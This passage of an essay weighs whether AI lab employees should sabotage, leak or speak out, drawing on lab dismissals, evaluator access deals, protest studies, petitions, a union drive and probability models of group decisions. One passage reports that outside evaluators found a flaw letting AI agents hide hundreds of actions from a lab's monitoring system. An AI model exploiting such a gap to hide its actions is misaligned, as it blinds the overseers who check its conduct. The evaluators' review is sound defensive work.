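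The unilateralist's curse and dishonesty also have different remedies. An employee can avoid the curse by consulting everyone else who could act and deferring to a majority. That doesn't make her honest, since ten employees who agree to sabotage a project still deceive the people who trusted them. Several executives took part in the fraud at FTX, and their agreement didn't protect the customers. Conversely, two hundred honest people who would each publish a dangerous discovery under their own names are still subject to the curse.

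### Do these norms protect reckless employers?

An employee who keeps every promise to a dangerous company may help it stay dangerous. A lab's managers could also praise integrity to keep staff quiet, regardless of their own promises to the public.

The history of FTX gives this objection some support. In 2018 a group of employees left Alameda and described Bankman-Fried as reckless. When he later became enormously successful, several of them decided they had been wrong. A commenter on MacAskill's reflections had privately estimated in November 2021 that there was a 10% annual chance of FTX customers losing money, though they had hacks and bad investments in mind, not fraud. They tried to get others to discuss several worries about FTX, but many were too busy or were afraid to share sensitive information. Another commenter pointed out that people who kept close ties to FTX also kept access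 to its money.

MacAskill thinks effective altruists should now follow ordinary rules more strictly than other people do. For example, where almost everyone drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, he wants them to drive at 30. A commenter replied that this was the wrong lesson, because most effective altruists had bent the rules only as much as other people do, while Bankman-Fried had broken them far more seriously and those who noticed had failed to stop him. The commenter thought effective altruists mainly needed the courage to confront each other.

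The two lessons conflict only if integrity means doing what an employer wants. Applying Christiano's test instead means considering what would happen if everyone, including regulators and the public, knew what kind of person the engineer was. They would probably be glad to know that lab staff report serious dangers to someone who can investigate. Such reporting would mainly threaten labs that don't intend to keep their safety promises. Far fewer people would welcome employees who secretly destroy work whenever they judge it too dangerous, since many would expect the next saboteur to be wrong.

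People can use the label "naive consequentialism" to silence others. A 2025 post objects to how people use the label, which its title calls a "thought terminating cliche". Someone who applies it to the engineer should be able to name what she has left out, such as the access that other safety staff would lose. Otherwise, the label gives the engineer no reason to change her mind.

### Clean hands and eight billion lives

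If the engineer is right and everyone dies because she wouldn't break a promise, it would be absurd to praise her for keeping it. Yudkowsky takes this kind of objection seriously. He considers replying that a human could never be certain enough that killing one person would save five, but says this seems to him "like a dodge", because the world is cruel enough to force such choices on people.

The philosopher Bernard Williams offered a deeper defence of refusing. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) discusses one of his best-known examples, in which a chemist called George is offered a job developing weapons he abhors. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this made George too responsible for what other people do and required him to treat his deepest convictions as one more item in a calculation.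 By the same reasoning, the engineer is not responsible for a disaster her managers cause in the way she would be for one she caused herself.

But Williams uses "integrity" to mean being true to one's own deepest commitments, whereas Christiano uses it to mean being someone others can rely on. If the engineer's deepest commitment is to prevent human extinction, integrity in Williams's sense might even push her towards sabotage. The distinction between what she does and what she allows would also be little comfort to the other people who would die if she let the catastrophe happen.

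Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, has a more practical reply. He argues that the best set of rules would include a rule about preventing disasters, which could override the rules against lying and breaking promises. His theory doesn't require an employee to honor a contract if doing so would let everyone die. But everyone who considers sabotaging a lab to prevent extinction believes that they face a disaster, so the ordinary rules might not restrain any of them.

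Whether an exception for people who fear catastrophe does more good than harm depends on how often they are right and how much harm their mistakes do. If a mistaken act does as much harm as a justified one does good, more than half of the people who use the exception have to be right. If a mistake does only a tenth as much harm, one in ten is enough. If it does ten times as much, more than 90% have to be right. A false alarm to a regulator does far less harm than mistakenly publishing model weights, so an exception for breaking confidentiality to warn a regulator can be broad, while one for publishing weights would have to be extremely narrow.

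The relevant figure is how often people as certain as the engineer have been right, which may be much lower than her own confidence. Nobody has that figure for sabotage meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. If she claims the exception anyway, she is staking everyone else's lives on her guess at it.

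## How do labs, governments and the public react?

If the engineer sabotages the training run, the harm from other people's reactions could outweigh the benefit of the delay. Her managers might restrict information, stop trusting safety staff and shut out outside evaluators, and politicians and the public might turn against the cause of AI safety. The dismissals at OpenAI give some evidence that managers would restrict information and lose trust in safety staff. The evidence that they would shut out outside evaluators is weaker, and politicians have mostly sympathised with AI employees who speak openly. There is no publicly known case of sabotage at an AI lab, so how anyone would react to it is conjecture.

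### Tighter secrecy

Within weeks of The Information's story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's investigators were asking employees to unlock their personal phones. The story clearly set off that inquiry, but its lasting effect on OpenAI's security is harder to show, because the company had other reasons to restrict access and would probably have done so even if nobody had spoken to a journalist. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) relays a Reuters report that people had warned executives and the board about overly broad access to internal documents. In August, before the story appeared, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work, according to one source. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of putting a recording device in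 an executive conference room.

Some of these restrictions make a catastrophe less likely. They make model weights harder to steal, and they weaken the unilateralist's curse by reducing the number of people who could act alone. But if a lab also limits who can read its safety tests, fewer employees can notice a danger, and a worried employee has fewer informed colleagues to consult.

### Frightened colleagues

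Hindustan Times reports that Tomek Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. In their open letter, he and the other two dismissed researchers wrote that OpenAI's staff had been able to disagree openly until that week, and had been encouraged to draw on outside experts. They worried that employees were now "unclear on where they stand", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders replied that debates about safety happen there every day and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

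The evidence that OpenAI staff were afraid is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. The blogger thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, but they may also have agreed with the company or not known enough to take a side.

Even an employee who doubts the researchers' story has reason to be more careful. Understanding AI notes that she may soon have to decide whether to raise a concern of her own, without knowing why OpenAI really fired them. thezvi thinks reassurances won't be enough unless OpenAI also gives something up to show it means them, and suggests that an early test would be whether it sets clear and reasonable rules on working with outsiders.

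Any fear among staff may come from the difficulty of proving retaliation as well as from the dismissals. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation in such a case is a warning to everyone still at the company.

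Safety work also suffers when the people doing it lose their jobs. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, it lost its main technical contact with METR. If all three researchers are telling the truth, they were dismissed after an inquiry set off by someone else's leak. A person deciding whether to leak may weigh the risk to her own career but forget that investigators will also question her colleagues.

### Access for outside evaluators

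Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR and three other organisations, although all four work under restrictions. The order of events makes it hard to blame every restriction on the leak or the dismissals.

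| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July to 11 August | METR and Redwood Research review OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company |
| 1 September | The Information publishes its story about Astra |
| Around 1 October | OpenAI dismisses the three researchers |
| 5 October | Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking strict control over what evaluators publish |
| 8 October | Anthropic appears to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators |
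| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access, which excludes model architectures |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood publish a summary of their review |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators |

The summer review shows that such access can be useful and that a lab can tightly control it. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review ended three weeks before the Astra story,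 so the leak and the dismissals could not have affected how OpenAI ran it. They might have made OpenAI stricter about the summary, which came out later, but no published evidence shows this.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures remain off limits. The Astra story may have strengthened Anthropic's fear that architectures would leak. Labs also worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time.

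Anthropic's terms for METR became more generous in the weeks after the dismissals. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. A leak scandal therefore doesn't always make a lab less open to outsiders. Amodei had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence in September, so Anthropic would have looked bad if it had insisted on control.

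OpenAI's November agreements are better evidence of backlash because they restrict conversations between evaluators and staff, which were part of the dispute over the dismissals. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher complaining that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

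OpenAI might have written these rules because of the dispute, or might have written them anyway to protect its secrets. It says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. If the engineer's sabotage led her lab to adopt rules like these, a colleague with better evidence would find it harder to reach the outsiders who could check that evidence.

### How effective altruism lost standing

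Many people in the technology industry blamed effective altruism when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Three days later, Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, noted that at least two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. He predicted that the affair would make it even less popular. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched" $80 billion. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

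The movement most clearly lost its formal power at OpenAI, since Toner and McCauley both left the board. By July 2024 Microsoft was satisfied enough with the new board to give up its observer seat, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Critics had blamed the movement before anyone had properly explained Altman's firing, and the later WilmerHale review found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for it. People who take a drastic step can't control which cause the public associates with it, especially if they don't explain why they acted.

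Effective altruists lost goodwill and two powerful seats, but how much influence they lost elsewhere in the industry is harder to say. Roberts called the firing "another" black eye because the collapse of FTX had damaged the movement's reputation a year earlier. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, but that followed the departure of both its leaders, and nobody has shown that the board crisis caused it. Concern about AI risk survived, and many of the effective altruists' worries spread to people outside the movement. Jasmine Wang guessed that 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees had signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, as thezvi reports, and Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September.

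### Experiments on disruptive protest

Psychologists and sociologists have tested how the public reacts to extreme protest. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) with Americans recruited online. Participants learned about a protest by a group such as animal rights activists or opponents of Donald Trump or abortion. The protesters used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

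In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when it used extreme tactics. In five, they also became less supportive of its central cause, and their politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference. Participants tended to see the extreme acts as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the protesters and identify with them less. The researchers call this a dilemma because other studies had found that extreme protests can attract attention and pressure institutions.

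Two years later, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that one group's extreme tactics can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, and supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims did not have this effect. The researchers described the moderate group the same way each time, so it seemed less radical only by comparison.

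The two results are compatible because the 2020 experiments measured support for the movement that used the tactics, while the 2022 experiments measured support for a separate group. If both results applied to AI, sabotage might make people dislike the saboteur's movement but see METR or a politician who wants mandatory testing as more reasonable.

There are several reasons to doubt that these results apply to covert acts at a lab. Participants judged protests that anyone could see, but the public may never hear about a covert act. The main audience would be the employee's managers, who decide who keeps their access, whereas participants only gave opinions in an online study. The moderate group benefited because participants could tell the two groups apart. Managers who discover sabotage but not the saboteur can't do that, so they may suspect every worried employee, including those who would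 never have done it. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to a short description, not opinions a year later or changes in the law.

The first result may transfer better than the second if the saboteur confesses or the lab identifies her. The public would then have a person to judge, and many people would probably find her act immoral. But the participants who read about animal rights activists weren't told that the activists might have saved their lives, so people could be more forgiving of a saboteur whose fears they shared.

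### When insiders win support

Employees who spoke openly have often gained political support. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October about three "apparent whistleblowers", researchers OpenAI had fired. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

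Their letter also brought up an earlier internal warning. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The warning didn't prevent the attack, but after the New York Times reported the warning, members of Congress could ask why OpenAI had not told them about it.

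Jacob Coxon's resignation may have had a similar effect. The same week, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* suggests that lawmakers were partly responding to Coxon. But both senators cited the Hugging Face attack, which might have led them to act even if he hadn't resigned.

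The departures from OpenAI in 2024 also had some effect. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage, rather than the law, with making OpenAI back down over Daniel Kokotajlo's shares. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that, after Jan Leike's criticism, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that it would be fine if safety delayed new model releases. That July, a group of senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices, partly because of former employees' disclosures. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) suggests the company may have publicised its revision of restrictive employment contracts in response.

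These cases are good evidence that speaking out does not usually turn politicians against AI safety. They are weaker evidence that it makes AI safer, since a senator's letter doesn't change how a lab trains its models. They also provide little evidence about reactions to sabotage. When Greg Casar, who led the House letter, first heard about the dismissals, he asked what OpenAI was hiding, according to Common Dreams. He would have found it much harder to defend the researchers if OpenAI had shown that they had wrecked a training run.

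### Counting the backlash honestly

People on every side can have selfish reasons for misjudging backlash. A manager who predicts that a leak would end cooperation with evaluators is partly predicting his own decision, so his forecast also works as a threat. An employee afraid of losing her shares may tell herself that she is staying silent to protect the safety team. Safety researchers whose influence depends on good relations with labs may overestimate the damage a confrontation would do.

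Someone who wants to act has the opposite temptation, to tell herself that the lab would have restricted access anyway or to treat a harsh reaction as proof that it had something to hide. Critics can also overestimate how badly a lab will behave. Balesni feared that OpenAI would drop METR, which did not happen. He may still have been right to worry, because he and the others had warned OpenAI publicly, and that may have made it harder for the company to drop METR.

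The engineer should count only the difference that her act would make. Suppose her lab has a 20% chance of cutting off its evaluators within a year if she doesn't sabotage the run, and a 50% chance if she does. She should then count the increase of 30 percentage points against sabotage. A manager who blames her for the whole 50% exaggerates, but she deceives herself if she ignores the increase because the lab might have cut them off anyway. She should count political benefits in the same way. If a useful law has a 10% chance of passing without her disclosure and 12% with it, she can credit the disclosure with only two percentage points, however much press coverage she gets.

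She can't know these percentages, but she can write down her estimates before deciding and ask a colleague who dislikes her conclusion to estimate them for a similar past act. She should also make a separate estimate for the case where she is wrong about the run. If the lab shows that the run was safe, officials may pay less attention to the next employee who warns them, even if that employee has much better evidence.

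If staff stay silent whenever a lab might retaliate, any lab can silence them by making retaliation more likely. The engineer therefore has some reason to send her evidence to a regulator even if she expects her managers to punish the safety team for it, although she should still weigh the harm to her colleagues. She can't defend sabotage this way, because even a lab that welcomes criticism would have to restrict access after someone damaged its systems.

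## Is it better to act together?

Lab employees who act only when most of them agree will make far fewer harmful mistakes than employees who can each act alone. This works only if their errors are mostly independent and they ask people who might say no. Staff at AI labs have organised petitions, open letters and a union drive, with mixed results.

### Requiring a majority

Take the earlier group of ten people with independent errors, each of whom has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring an act with a value of −1. If any of them can act alone, there is an 82% chance that somebody does. Suppose instead that they agree to act only if at least six of them are in favour. The chance of a wrong act is then

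P(at least six agree) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.16<sup>k</sup> × 0.84<sup>10−k</sup>, added up from k = 6 to k = 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of ten. The answer is about 0.2%. If the act has a value of +1, the two probabilities change places, and at least six people agree about 99% of the time.

| How many of the ten must agree | Chance that a harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good act (+1) goes ahead |
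|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 20% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 80% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 18% |

If all ten must agree, each of them has a veto, and the group abandons most good acts.

A majority rule also changes what a person can infer when her choice decides the outcome. Suppose good and harmful acts are equally common, all ten people follow their own estimates, and she is in favour. If anyone can act alone, her choice decides the outcome only when the other nine are against, and the chance that the act is good is about one in 600,000. If six must agree, her choice decides the outcome only when exactly five of the others are in favour, and the chance that the act is good is about 97%.

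Shared errors make the rule less reliable. If half the variance in each person's error comes from a common source, six or more people will approve a harmful act about 8% of the time and a good one about 89% of the time.

The rule fails if an organiser asks only people who are already alarmed. Among two hundred employees with independent errors, about 32 will wrongly favour an act with a value of −1, so an organiser who looks for six supporters will find them. Agreement from six out of ten colleagues picked at random is much better evidence than six volunteers out of two hundred. The engineer should therefore choose whom to ask before she knows their views, and count those who disagree with her.

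### What petitions have achieved

Google's staff won the clearest victory in 2018, when thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google withdrew from the project and publicly committed not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

The victory didn't last. Google quietly removed the commitment from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, and later agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing that deal. The petition kept Google out of Maven for several years but did not end the project, which the US military has reportedly used to select targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google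 AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

In early 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI tried to act together. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use, and the employees thought it was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote in a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly 1,000 people eventually signed, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. The signatories had learned that many employees at the other company agreed with them, but they had not said what they would do if their employers ignored the letter.

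A much smaller group wrote "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI" in June 2024. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. The signers asked companies not to make agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and to support a culture of open criticism. The current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

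Google DeepMind still had such an agreement two years later. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher there, had signed a contract in 2024 that he said "forbids any criticism forever". He raised it in a formal disclosure in September 2026, but nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. On 21 October, after resigning, he posted the clause online. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had also resigned, described hers to the BBC the same day. Colleagues checked their contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. Nine days after the two went public, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google also dropped the restriction on former employees from new contracts. The public complaint quickly succeeded where the private one had failed, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the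 number of people involved and how much to the publicity.

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition, drew far more people. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories at launch (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Korbak and colleagues count 394 from OpenAI. They credit Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing". The signatories wanted the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI research but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

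That restraint won signatures but made them less informative. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the petition was "softpedaling" because it said a good outcome was "not guaranteed" from a technology that might destroy civilisation. He thought bridge engineers would look bad if they wrote that way about a bridge. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, answered that people could sign this wording even if they weren't yet ready to slow down or disagreed about how great the danger was. If so, the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees think AI may kill everyone. It is easier to tell whether people have separate reasons or are repeating the same one when they explain their fears in their own words, as in the video testimonies Palisade Research gathered in September 2026.

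Staff who signed the petition also weren't defying OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An early count that thezvi reproduces, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. That is about 4% of the three labs' combined staff, less than half of Wang's guess for the labs as a whole. The petition wasn't a vote, though, and many people who didn't sign may have agreed with it, been afraid to sign or never seen it. Even in a vote, 4% support wouldn't show that the petition was a good idea, because in the model 16% of a group will favour even a harmful act.

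### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's London staff went beyond petitions because managers had ignored theirs. An employee told The National that two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, had produced only "non-answers" (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. They wanted Google to end the Israeli and US militaries' use of its AI, restore its 2018 commitment, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

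The 98% came from people who had already joined the union. DeepMind's wider staff had not voted, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, though some headlines announced that DeepMind's employees had voted to unionise. The vote therefore polled only people who were already alarmed. British law provides a remedy, a ballot in which employees who disagree with the organisers can vote against them. A petition would not record their disagreement. On 12 November the union and a partner, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

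*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the vote was approaching and the organisers hoped more than half of about 1,200 eligible staff would take part. Even if the organisers win, they may not be able to bargain over what they care about most. Managers argue that a union may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company accepts. Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

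The employees have also discussed a research strike, in which they would stop improving Gemini but keep doing the rest of their jobs. Like a work-to-rule protest, a research strike happens openly and has little effect unless many people join. Managers can negotiate, find replacements or wait.

In the United States, employees may not need a recognised union to act together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* explains that the law protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers, so a company can't fire them for organising or for striking over working conditions. Some safety demands count as demands about working conditions, such as whistleblower protection or adequate staffing for safety teams. Employees can also strike over a danger unrelated to their working conditions, but then the company may fire them. The blogger thinks a company would hesitate to do so,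 because leading researchers are nearly irreplaceable and dismissing dozens of them would make national news.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Most employees have less bargaining power than a famous researcher. In 2024, Google fired 28 people who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Someone who loses her job at a lab may also forfeit shares worth more than her house, and if her visa depends on the job, she may have to leave the country. Confidentiality rules make it harder to find allies, since she may not be allowed to tell a colleague on another team what worries her.

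The first person to object takes most of the risk, and each later objector makes it harder for managers to single anyone out. Suppose a hundred of the engineer's two hundred colleagues would each refuse to work on the run if at least fifty others refused too. If nobody wants to be first, they all keep working, and the managers conclude that the staff support the run.

A conditional pledge can break this deadlock. Each person promises to refuse only if at least fifty others make the same promise, and a lawyer keeps the names secret until that happens. Signing early then carries almost no risk, so all hundred can sign. If too few sign, the lawyer destroys the list, and the managers never learn who was on it.

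The organisers have to choose the required number of signatures carefully. On average, 32 of the two hundred people would wrongly favour a harmful act, which is easily enough if only ten signatures are needed. If their errors were independent, the number would reach 51 less than 0.1% of the time. The lawyer should also keep the running total secret, so that people don't sign just because others have. Even then, a person who expects the pledge to fail may sign without thinking hard about whether she means it.

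Astral Codex Ten extends the idea to rival labs. If OpenAI told its staff to build a model that is hard to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise build one first, the staff could ask Anthropic's employees to promise to strike if their company tried. Neither lab would then need to fear losing ground to the other. The Irish Times reports that executives worry an agreement to slow down would break competition law, so they can't easily make such a deal themselves. The blogger concedes that the employees' version might be illegal too, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could build the model anyway. He would welcome legally borderline cases, partly because the courts might not reach a decision before AGI arrives, but this is a poor argument for people who want labs to respect legal limits.

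An elected staff representative can pass on a worry without naming the person who raised it, and can hear the managers' side in confidence. She can also make an honest company's promises more credible, since somebody inside would object if it broke them. After the September resignations, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff formed to help workers hold their companies to such promises. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, urged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

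Employees also need somewhere to take evidence that they can't share with colleagues. Psst, a nonprofit, gives worried technology workers confidential legal advice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also supports insiders and has surveyed employees of leading labs about what stops them from speaking, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Outside evaluators could do more if employees were free to approach them. An evaluator who interviewed ten employees separately would learn whether each had a different reason for concern or all had the same one, without any of them telling the others what they knew.

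Employees may not have this bargaining power for long. Researchers at the leading labs are trying to automate their own work, and Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that if they succeed, they will be the first to lose their leverage. A strike threatens a company much less if AI systems can carry on the research.

### When the majority has shares

If staff share a bias, a majority of them can be wrong, and adding more voters won't correct the error. Suppose a pause would have a value of +1, but owning shares makes each employee rate it 1.5 points lower. In a group of ten, at least six would then support the pause only about 5% of the time. Among two hundred employees with the same bias, a majority would almost never support it. The OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 had a share sale at stake.

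Self-interest can also lead researchers to support a pause. Astral Codex Ten suggests that organisers start with the threat AI poses to researchers' own jobs, because that would attract colleagues who don't worry about extinction. It probably would, but a vote won that way would be weaker evidence that a pause makes the world safer.

Even an unbiased staff would be deciding for everyone else. Suppose that five labs each let ten employees vote on whether to build a model with a value of −1, that six votes are enough, and that half of each employee's error is shared by the whole lab. The chance that at least one lab builds it is about one in three, compared with 58% when one person decides at each lab. That is better, but the lab whose staff are most favourable to the model still decides for the world. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" accept this point. One of them, Jason Wolfe of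 OpenAI, wants democratic processes, not individual labs, to set the pace of progress.

### Letting staff trigger an outside review

Staff could meet both objections by bringing their evidence to an outside official who owns no shares in the lab and letting the official decide. In the next table, the act is pausing a run, and the official has access to the lab's records and makes independent errors half as large as an employee's. The last column assumes the same financial bias as before.

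| Who can pause the run? | A harmful pause (−1) happens | A good pause (+1) happens | A good pause happens when shares bias the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten employees | 82% | almost 100% | 98% |
| Six of the ten together | 0.2% | 99% | 5% |
| The official, if three of the ten ask for a review | 0.5% | 98% | 63% |
| The official, if any one of the ten asks | 2% | 98% | 95% |

A majority vote works best when nobody is biased, but it nearly always fails when everybody is. Letting any one employee ask for a review works well in both cases, but it takes more time because the official would also have to look into most harmless runs. Joint action is still useful under this rule, because an official with limited time will probably look first at a concern that several employees have raised independently.

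No existing overseer fully matches the official in the table. METR has no shares in the labs, but it depends on them for access, can't order them to stop, and has no mandate from voters. Legislators have that mandate, and almost two thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, according to an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. But governments have interests of their own. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk". An agency that answers to the same administration might fairly judge a complaint about a reckless training run but not one about a dangerous military contract, which is the kind that started the union drive in London.
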